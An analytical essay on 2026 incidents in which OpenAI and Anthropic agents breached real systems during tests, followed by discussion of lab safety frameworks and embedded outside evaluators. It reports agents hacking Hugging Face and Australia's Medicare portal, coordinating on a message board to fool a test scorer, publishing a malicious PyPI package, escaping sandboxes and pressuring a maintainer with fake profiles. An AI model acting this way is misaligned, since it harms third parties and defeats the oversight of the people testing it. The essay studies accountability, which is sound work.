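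In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board and, by July 13, more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer. They used login credentials left exposed online, got into Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the other agents.

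Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing which model was behind it, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own network on July 19, six days after the attack had ended. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI connected its test with the break-in only when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials. OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public the next day.

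OpenAI headlined its first post "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Constellation Research's *OpenAI details how its models went rogue, attacked Hugging Face* called this "somewhat laughable", since one partner's models had hacked the other. OpenAI's technical report in August was far more open and drew lessons about both its security and its models' behaviour. But the company described the agents' actions as "a byproduct" of their attempts to solve the exercises, and wrote that the lessons "extend to the entire AI industry". Amodei likewise warned in September against treating the attack as one company's failure.

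Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, blamed "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices" (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). Burke's Associated Press story, which ABC News ran, described the summer's incidents as showing labs "failing to police themselves or design safe experiments".

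The public has a detailed independent account of what the agents did in this case, but has to rely mostly on OpenAI for what its staff did. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts, but their remit covered the agents' behaviour in late June and July. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI also hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its key findings.

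### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent had also got into the Medicare Statistics Portal, which holds data on Australia's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in September. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes him as saying that nobody's personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage".

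OpenAI had taken months to tell the Australian government about the breach. Albanese said this was "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he complained to Altman directly and described the incident in a speech to the United Nations, and that the breach may have affected three other government systems.

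The agent's abilities help to explain the break-in but not the delay, because people decide when a company contacts a government. A company may take a long time to discover a breach, which suggests poor monitoring, or to tell the victim after discovering it, which suggests that somebody chose to wait. Both are company conduct, but they call for different remedies. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the victim on the day it made the connection, so it can act quickly.

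Some of the lost time may not have been OpenAI's fault, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal "delays and worries in Canberra". But Australian officials had no reason to check what else OpenAI's agents had reached until the company contacted them.

### Anthropic blames its own set-up

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. All three happened during hacking exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

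In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that programmers install Python software from, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Early on, the model wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation.

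In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software around a model that lets it act. The company said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It made a similar argument in a letter to Congress, which Nathan Calvin included in his October list of complaints. According to the list, as Mowshowitz reproduces it, Anthropic had called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not "evidence of misaligned goals".

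Blaming the set-up was the more comfortable explanation for Anthropic, though it also seems to be the focus on company conduct that critics had been asking for since 2023. An engineer can close an open connection in an afternoon, whereas a model that hacks strangers is a flaw in Anthropic's product. Blaming the set-up also let Anthropic compare itself favorably with OpenAI, whose agents had exploited an unknown flaw to get out, while Claude had used a path that somebody left open.

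On August 10, Rep. Greg Casar and 21 other members of Congress sent Anthropic a letter with 17 questions (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). In one, they challenged the evidence for the "operational" label, which seemed to rest on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. They noted that Anthropic's own researchers had found that a model's written reasoning often omits what drives its behaviour, and asked whether the company had run any other tests.

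Anthropic ran other tests and changed its mind. By August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it was describing both a security failure and two problems with the models. These were recklessness and motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on. In a later, longer assessment, Anthropic regretted making "such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

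For that assessment, researchers edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw and restarted it from points partway through the incident. Stronger signs that the internet was real barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had also taken comfort that its newest model stopped by itself once it recognised a real target, but when researchers re-ran that incident, the model usually continued. Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

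Anthropic's statement to Congress was defensible in a narrow sense, because the company has found no sign that Claude was pursuing any goal except the exercise it had been given. But a model without "misaligned goals" can still be reckless, and a legislator reading the statement would probably have concluded that the model was fine. Anthropic later walked the statement back.

On September 2, the day he criticised OpenAI's sandboxing, Casar (2026) also wrote to Anthropic. He was troubled that Mythos 5 had reached a correct conclusion and then reasoned its way out of it. He also complained that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic had not started looking until two days after OpenAI's announcement. He criticised both the model and the company, which was reasonable because both had failed.

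### Two causes that multiply

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that safety is not a property of an AI model. They gave the example of a phishing email, which tricks people into giving away passwords. Its text can be identical to an honest company's message. The harm depends on who sends it and where its link leads, and the model that wrote the text has no access to that information. They concluded that many defences have to be outside the model, for example in the software that scans incoming email.

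They were writing mainly about people who misuse chatbots, but the argument is even stronger for agents. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach points out that tools, permissions, network paths, monitoring and time all shaped what OpenAI's models could do. Both labs say the safeguards on their released products would have caught or blocked what happened in these tests. If they are right, the same model can be dangerous in one system and fairly safe in another. Casar objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check the company's claim without the logs.

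The model still matters. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake profiles to pressure its maintainer. Similar recklessness appeared in two organisations' tests, one of which involved no accidental internet connection, and this suggests that the problem went beyond Irregular's set-up.

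A rough calculation shows how the two causes combine. If a lab runs 100,000 tests and a mistake leaves an open connection in one of every thousand, there are 100 openings.

| | Model does harm in 80% of openings | Model does harm in 30% of openings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 openings | 80 incidents | 30 incidents |
| 10 openings, after better checks | 8 incidents | 3 incidents |

The number of openings is made up, but the pattern holds for any figures. An incident requires both an opening and a reckless model, so no percentage of the 80 incidents can be assigned to the model alone, just as no percentage of a rectangle's area comes from its width alone. It is more useful to ask which number the company can reduce, and what it would have to give up to do so.

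The calculation assumes that the two numbers are independent. This assumption fits Anthropic's incidents but fits OpenAI's less well, because the agents in OpenAI's incidents created an opening themselves. As models get better at hacking, the number of openings depends less on the engineers and more on the model.

A company's training decisions also influence how its models behave. Anthropic wrote in August that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month from April, and during that time flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems, including tasks a model could pass by cheating. Some flawed environments had stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed automatic warnings as false alarms.

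To test the effects of flawed training, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Anthropic suspects that flawed training contributed to the real incidents, but it has not found a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. OpenAI reports that training may also have contributed to its prototype's behavior. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July had been in training while an earlier board was running, so they may have learned then that a board was useful.

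### Warnings from May to July

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing seven people. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber seal in one of the rockets. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. Each time they analysed the damage and judged it acceptable, and the next shuttle came back safely, so a little more damage came to seem normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that most people had followed the rules, under pressure to keep to a schedule and with information about the danger scattered across the organisation. She rejected the popular story that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives.

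OpenAI's own timeline of the weeks before the Hugging Face attack invites the comparison.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The warning didn't reach the leaders responsible for incidents |
| June 27 | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
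| July 5 | Artifactory had crashed, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found and told the manufacturer the next day |
| July 7 | | OpenAI resumed the hacking tests |

The agents created their new message board on July 8. The responders in June knew about the old one, but OpenAI writes that its significance was "not apparent" to the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents. That closely resembles the scattered information Vaughan describes. The advice of June 27 also looks like deviance becoming normal, because people who run hacking tests every day may see an agent that hacks something as a sign that the test is working.

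But Vaughan had years of NASA's records and interviews to draw on, while the public has a brief account of that day from OpenAI itself. The company also reacted firmly on July 5, and people who had grown used to the problem might not have. Its mistake that week seems to have been thinking the repair was complete. Vaughan also warned that signals look much clearer after a disaster than before. OpenAI likewise concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

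Her account may fit Anthropic at least as well. The company says its system cards for earlier models described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness. Claude Fable 5, for instance, made excuses for price-fixing in a business simulation. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing such findings. But if a company reports a fault, releases the model and sees nothing terrible happen, its staff may come to regard the fault as routine.

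### Would a careful company have avoided this?

Defenders of the labs can reply that some of these failures would have happened under the best management. Nobody yet knows how to train a model that reliably behaves well. Anthropic calls this "unsettled science" and admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Even Artifactory's manufacturer didn't know about the flaw that OpenAI's agents used in July. Elon Musk said of the Claude incidents that they "will happen frequently as AI becomes smarter and more agentic", Common Dreams reported.

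The sociologist Charles Perrow made a more general version of this argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He held that when a system's parts interact in complicated ways and affect one another quickly, small faults will sometimes combine into disasters that no operator could have foreseen. Hundreds of agents sharing discoveries through a storage service fit that description well.

This reply is persuasive about the models' behaviour but much less so about the harm. OpenAI couldn't have fixed a flaw that nobody had found, but it could have stopped the tests on June 27, or kept the tests off Artifactory until it understood how the agents had been using it. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and it admits it relied largely on a single layer of defence.

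The precautions it now asks its partners to take are mostly ordinary: checking that the sandbox is sealed, making sure the exercise can be solved, telling the model what is off limits, and watching the test while it runs. The labs could therefore probably have prevented the incidents of 2026 with methods they already had, although those methods would not have prevented the recklessness behind them.

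Later accidents may not be avoidable in that way, if models become able to get out of any sandbox. But Perrow didn't think that unavoidable accidents excused the people in charge. He concluded that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power, because no management could make them safe enough. If he was right, the reply moves the question from how well a company ran its test to whether it should have trained the model or run so many agents at once. The labs would answer that skipping the tests is dangerous too, since customers would then get models whose abilities nobody had measured. That is a good reason to test, but it hardly justifies running tests without watching them closely.

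### What an incident report should contain

The explanation a company chooses for a harm affects what it fixes. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) focuses on companies that shift blame onto users, but its similar point about causes and remedies also applies here. If Anthropic had stuck to its July explanation, it would have had good reason to secure its test environments but little reason to add the tests for recklessness that it now runs before releasing a model.

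Readers can separate the two kinds of cause only if a report contains evidence that could point either way.

| What to report | Result that points to the set-up or its managers | Result that points to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier warnings, who saw them and what they decided | Staff had seen similar behaviour and let it continue | Nothing like it had appeared before |
| The instructions, network access and missing safeguards | Somebody left an opening or gave false information | The model got past several working barriers |
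| The same model in a properly sealed environment | It does no harm | It finds a way out |
| Other models in the same environment | They do the same harm | They stop |
| Re-runs with clearer evidence that the target is real | The model stops | The model carries on |
| How the company trained the model | Reviewers let through tasks that rewarded cheating | Nobody can find a cause |

As the last row shows, a fault in the model may result from a decision about training, so a report shouldn't stop at blaming the model. It should also give the dates when each incident began, when the company discovered it and when the company told each victim. In the Medicare case, those dates would show whether OpenAI was slow to discover the incident or slow to tell the victims about it.

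Anthropic said it was following a "blameless postmortem culture", in which engineers study a failure without punishing individuals, so that people report their mistakes. A company can follow this practice and still report the role of the person who made a decision, what they knew and why they made it, without naming them.

Outsiders also need some of the raw evidence. Casar complained that neither company had released its logs. Anthropic has since published the full Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to let METR examine the others. It has a fair reason not to publish everything, since transcripts can expose the victims' weaknesses. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. It could make that review most useful by explaining why the on-call staff let the test continue on June 27, whom they consulted, and what would have been lost by stopping it.

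## Do safety frameworks and outside evaluators hold companies to account?

AI labs have written their own safety frameworks, which set out in advance the tests and safeguards that apply when a model reaches a given level of capability. People who work on the governance of AI companies cite these frameworks against the complaint that labs talk only about what their models can do. They argue that a lab tests for dangerous abilities so that the results will oblige it to act.

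Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, explained the logic of these commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company promises to have certain protections in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model until they are ready. Building codes work in much the same way. A code may require sprinklers based on a building's height, but the builder is responsible for meeting that requirement.

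Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing a finished model is not enough. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues that many risks depend as much on a company's "procedures, controls, and norms" as on the model. Its examples are whether a company's monitoring covers every place where it runs a model and how staff respond to an alarm.

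Safety frameworks are a good answer to the critics in principle, because they base rules for a lab's conduct on its models' capabilities. In practice, they work only if a lab can't easily move a capability threshold when a model gets close to it, and if someone outside the lab can tell whether the model has crossed it.

### From a test to a release

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, rewrote it in April 2025, and applied it in August 2026 to Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes what happened. The April 2025 version of the framework sets out who is supposed to decide.

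| Step | What the framework asks for | What OpenAI did with Astra | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Measure dangerous abilities | Ran its own evaluations over a few days and consulted experts | OpenAI's researchers |
| Threshold | Compare the results with two levels, High and Critical | Concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out Critical | A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's senior staff |
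| Safeguards | At High, protect the model before release; at Critical, protect it during development too | Isolated its test environments, restricted network access and monitored every use of Astra as an agent | The same group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation |
| Release | Accept the remaining risk or hold the model back | Released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November | The chief executive or a deputy; the board can reverse the decision |

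The thresholds are specific. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, without human help. It also qualifies if, given only a goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

OpenAI acted, and lost time and money by doing so, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Tests of such abilities rarely give a clear answer, so a company required to act only when it was certain could carry on whenever the results were in doubt.

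The last column of the table is less reassuring, because everyone in it works for OpenAI or sits on its board. Under the 2025 text, the chief executive can also accept a risk that the Safety Advisory Group advised against. In its announcement about Astra, OpenAI wrote that the evidence "led us to conclude last night", without specifying who "us" was or which of these people decided anything. A framework can require a company to act on a fact about its model without requiring it to name who made the decision, which accountability requires.

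### Clauses that let companies out

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if another lab releases a system with High or Critical abilities and doesn't protect it comparably. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

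These conditions prevent some of the damage. Suppose OpenAI's protections rate 8 out of 10 and a careless rival releases a similar model with protections of 2. OpenAI could lower its protections to 3 but not to 1. If every lab had the same clause, none could start a race to the bottom, because each would have to stay above somebody else. But if one lab lacked the clause, all the others could drop almost to its level. OpenAI reasons that once a dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere, strict safeguards on its own model protect few people. That may be true of a recipe for a weapon, but it is less true of a model that might break out of its developer's test environment, since a second such model doubles the chances of an escape.

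Anthropic went further in February 2026. In the third version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it withdrew its promise to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections. Amodei, who had already found such rules too rigid, defended the change as necessary flexibility.

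Anthropic mostly offers disclosure in place of the promise to stop. It publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records, for example, that in February 2026 the company set a goal of building, by January 2027, an automated method for finding ways around its filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match everything found by participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to look for such weaknesses. Anthropic compared the method's results with those of the bug bounty, decided in October that it had met the goal early, and took the goal off the roadmap.

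This is much more specific than a promise to take safety seriously. But Anthropic itself chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result. It can also change a goal if it records the old version, so outsiders can see the change afterwards but can't prevent it.

Disclosure has nevertheless revealed embarrassing facts about Anthropic's conduct. The August 2026 risk report runs to 186 pages, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists topics that include agents that ran without monitoring or restrictions and had access to sensitive resources, and a production training run in which Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. Critics accuse the labs of hiding this kind of failure behind talk of superintelligence.

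Anthropic's case for dropping the promise is respectable, because a promise that a company would break under pressure misleads everyone who relies on it. But a written commitment to stop also helps people inside a company. A safety researcher who wants to delay a launch can point to the rule, and her manager then has to argue against company policy. If the company only has to disclose its decisions, the manager can proceed with the launch and explain the decision in the next report.

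In the list that Mowshowitz reproduced, Nathan Calvin also objected to a second document, a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that Anthropic had created alongside its main policy. Calvin said it contained no binding rules on internal deployment, meaning the use of a model inside the company. Amodei again argued for flexibility, which is an odd thing to want for internal use given that models caused harm during testing in the summer of 2026.

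In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. The statement gives no test or threshold, so it depends entirely on what Amodei and his colleagues believe, even though it sounds stricter than the promise the company had withdrawn.

### Two weeks without reinforcement learning

OpenAI's framework passed a harder test that summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from a score. When OpenAI announced the pause on August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold while staff ran smaller experiments to check the model's behaviour and their safeguards.

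OpenAI gave two reasons, the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had committed in its framework to pausing development at the Critical threshold, and it had never before paused any development over safety. Axios thought this might be the first time any frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking ability.

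The changes to OpenAI's procedures may matter more than the two weeks. The company admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. The monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it checks.

OpenAI also changed what happens after a serious alarm. The system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On June 27, before the change, on-call staff had advised that there was no need to stop the hacking tests. A test of capability thus helped bring about a change in the company's own conduct.

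The pause was partial: some training and evaluation of Astra continued because it met the new security requirements. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It specified them that month, then resumed whatever it judged to meet them. OpenAI therefore complied with its own rule, but it wrote the standard in the same weeks it had to meet it. The company says the work involved "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figures, and its post mentions no outside check that the pause took place as described.

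Even so, the episode is the best evidence that a framework can restrain a company. OpenAI still had a written commitment to pause, and it acted on that commitment when a model seemed to reach the threshold. Anthropic, whose chief executive issues the starkest warnings, had dropped its own commitment six months earlier. Anthropic did delay a training run in November, so a company can slow down without a rule. But an outsider could have predicted OpenAI's pause from its published policy, whereas Anthropic's delay depended on its leaders' decision. OpenAI also announced that it would revise its framework, so it is unclear whether anybody will be able to predict the next pause.

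### Evaluators with desks

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the access of an employee. Amodei proposed the idea in his September essay, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI now both have such evaluators, on quite different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see the private evidence and tell the public their conclusions. On October 15 the company announced that it had started giving this access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The table compares METR's terms with those of Apollo Research, one of four organisations to which OpenAI gave access a month later.

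| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Access | Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools | What OpenAI agrees is needed for set questions, including selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Right to publish | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports | Apollo will publish two reports |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
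| What evaluators can tell readers about redactions | That they happened, and whether findings depended on the missing material | How they affect the conclusions |
| Who can end it | Anthropic, since no law obliges it to keep METR | It ends after four months unless the two sides agree to go on |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) details METR's access, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the announcements that Mowshowitz quotes give the OpenAI terms.

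OpenAI's other three partners have narrower assignments. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's evaluations detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings.

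NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI has not met that pledge, but thinks the company deserves credit for choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it to let anyone in. Both points seem fair. An evaluator who has to ask for each kind of record can only ask for those she knows about, so she may miss problems that an employee could come across by accident.

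Under Apollo's terms, its staff can't publish what they learn in conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Such a rule protects employees who speak loosely or get something wrong. But evaluators will find it easier to publish evidence about models than about managers, because transcripts record a model's behaviour, while a manager's decision to ignore a warning may be preserved only in people's memories.

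Their assignments also focus more on the models than on the company's conduct. Apollo will ask whether training encouraged models to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether monitors would notice. These questions are important, and the first and last concern OpenAI's work as much as its models. But nobody in the pilot is assigned to find out whether OpenAI overrode a safety objection to meet a launch date.

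### Karpf and the accountants

Karpf doubts that any of this can work without the state. He asks who would pay the evaluators, noting that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that if evaluators earned a fifth as much as the company employees working beside them, they would eventually apply to join the company. If they earned the same, the money would come from funders with a stake in the company. Either way, he expects the relationship to resemble that of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with Enron, an energy company it audited, which collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounts.

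*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes the same case about METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. It has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It refuses cash from the labs but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Some of its funding traces back to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a charity whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

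None of these ties proves that METR has softened a finding, and Gyges praises its candour. But an accountant with the same ties would probably have to decline the audit. METR has since become less vulnerable, at least financially. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which would pay for more staff and better salaries, though not salaries as high as Anthropic's.

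The comparison with Enron supports a slightly different conclusion from Karpf's. The law required Enron to have its accounts audited because its shares traded on the stock exchange, but Andersen approved them anyway. Enron chose its auditor and paid it $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. That was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was a vital client for the Houston partners who handled it. A legal duty to hire a monitor is not enough if the company picks the monitor and can reward it with other business. After the scandal, Congress banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and created a public board to inspect the auditors.

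Examiners paid by the government can also be too lenient. In 2009 David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision of banks at the New York Fed's request. He found that its examiners had often deferred to the banks they worked in. Karpf is right that bank supervisors have powers METR lacks, but they also need independence from the bank staff they see every day.

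By this standard, Accenture is a more worrying evaluator of Anthropic than METR is. Anthropic announced in September that Accenture, a consulting firm, would also embed evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will be paying the firm that assesses it, and that Anthropic admits pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses use AI, and in December 2025 it and Anthropic announced plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude.

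A firm that checks a company's products while building a business on them has much the same conflict of interest as Andersen had. (Accenture, then called Andersen Consulting, was part of the Andersen group until 2000, but it had nothing to do with Enron's audits.) Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially. Accenture is far too large to need Anthropic's fees, but that doesn't guarantee its independence, since Andersen didn't need Enron's fees either.

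### What METR has been willing to write

If Karpf is right, METR's reviews ought to be gentle, particularly where Anthropic controls publication. Three of them from 2026 allow a rough test.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It thought several of the supporting claims were weak, partly because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. METR wrote that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is evidence of safety, but NASA's managers took similar comfort from safe shuttle landings before the programme's fatal accidents.

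In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's broader claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They tentatively agreed, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also concluded, from examples Anthropic had left out of the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

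The outside evaluators thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, which is an unflattering judgement of the company's conduct. If the public was safe mostly because the models were too weak to do much harm, it will become less safe as Anthropic makes them stronger, unless the company's precautions improve at least as fast.

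The review is evidence against the simplest version of Karpf's objection, because it publicly called Anthropic's main safety argument inadequate, which a captured monitor would be unlikely to do. It was written under older and less favourable terms that let Anthropic veto the whole document or redact any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing and prompted only minor changes.

It tells us much less about embedded evaluators, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's written report and did not have the new access. They hadn't spent a year among the people they were assessing, and the revolving door Karpf describes takes time to develop. METR also could not make Anthropic respond. Karpf objects that monitors without state backing become lenient and that they have no power. So far the evidence counts against the first claim and supports the second.

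METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first work with higher access, appeared on November 5 and examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. That is a serious reason for anyone who fears a race, but a company protecting its trade secrets would give the same one, and readers can't tell how much each motive contributed.

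METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement about it. Cotra (2026) had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks the labs' safety claims are mostly too vague for anybody to verify or disprove. She wants outsiders to produce and publish much more evidence so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions. Publication also lets the public judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. After the Hugging Face investigation, she could write that a careful reader's interpretation was about as good as hers, which is not true for readers of the November assessment.

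On the same day, METR published a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's framework sets an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to its threshold for automated research since the previous report. In an if-then system, whoever decides that a model has crossed the threshold also decides whether the company has a duty. Anthropic makes that decision, although METR can disagree in public.

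### Grades for talking

The AI Safety Index is a quicker read than METR's reviews. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter. Its reviewers grade companies on about 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks and governance. The table shows the overall grades from the December 2025 edition and the institute's notes on one of the indicators, what each company says about extreme risk.

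| Company | Overall grade | What it says about extreme risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | The company and its leaders discuss it regularly and unprompted |
| OpenAI | C+ | The company and its leaders discuss it sometimes; Altman has become more optimistic |
| Google DeepMind | C | DeepMind's leaders discuss it regularly, Google's don't |
| xAI | D range | Musk discusses it, the company doesn't |
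| Meta | D range | The company and its leaders rarely discuss it |
| Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | D range | The companies rarely discuss it; some people at Z.ai and DeepSeek have begun to |

No company scored above a D for existential safety, the area that covers plans for controlling AI more capable than people. In the reviewers' opinion, therefore, the companies that issued the best-known warnings had no adequate plan for the danger they described.

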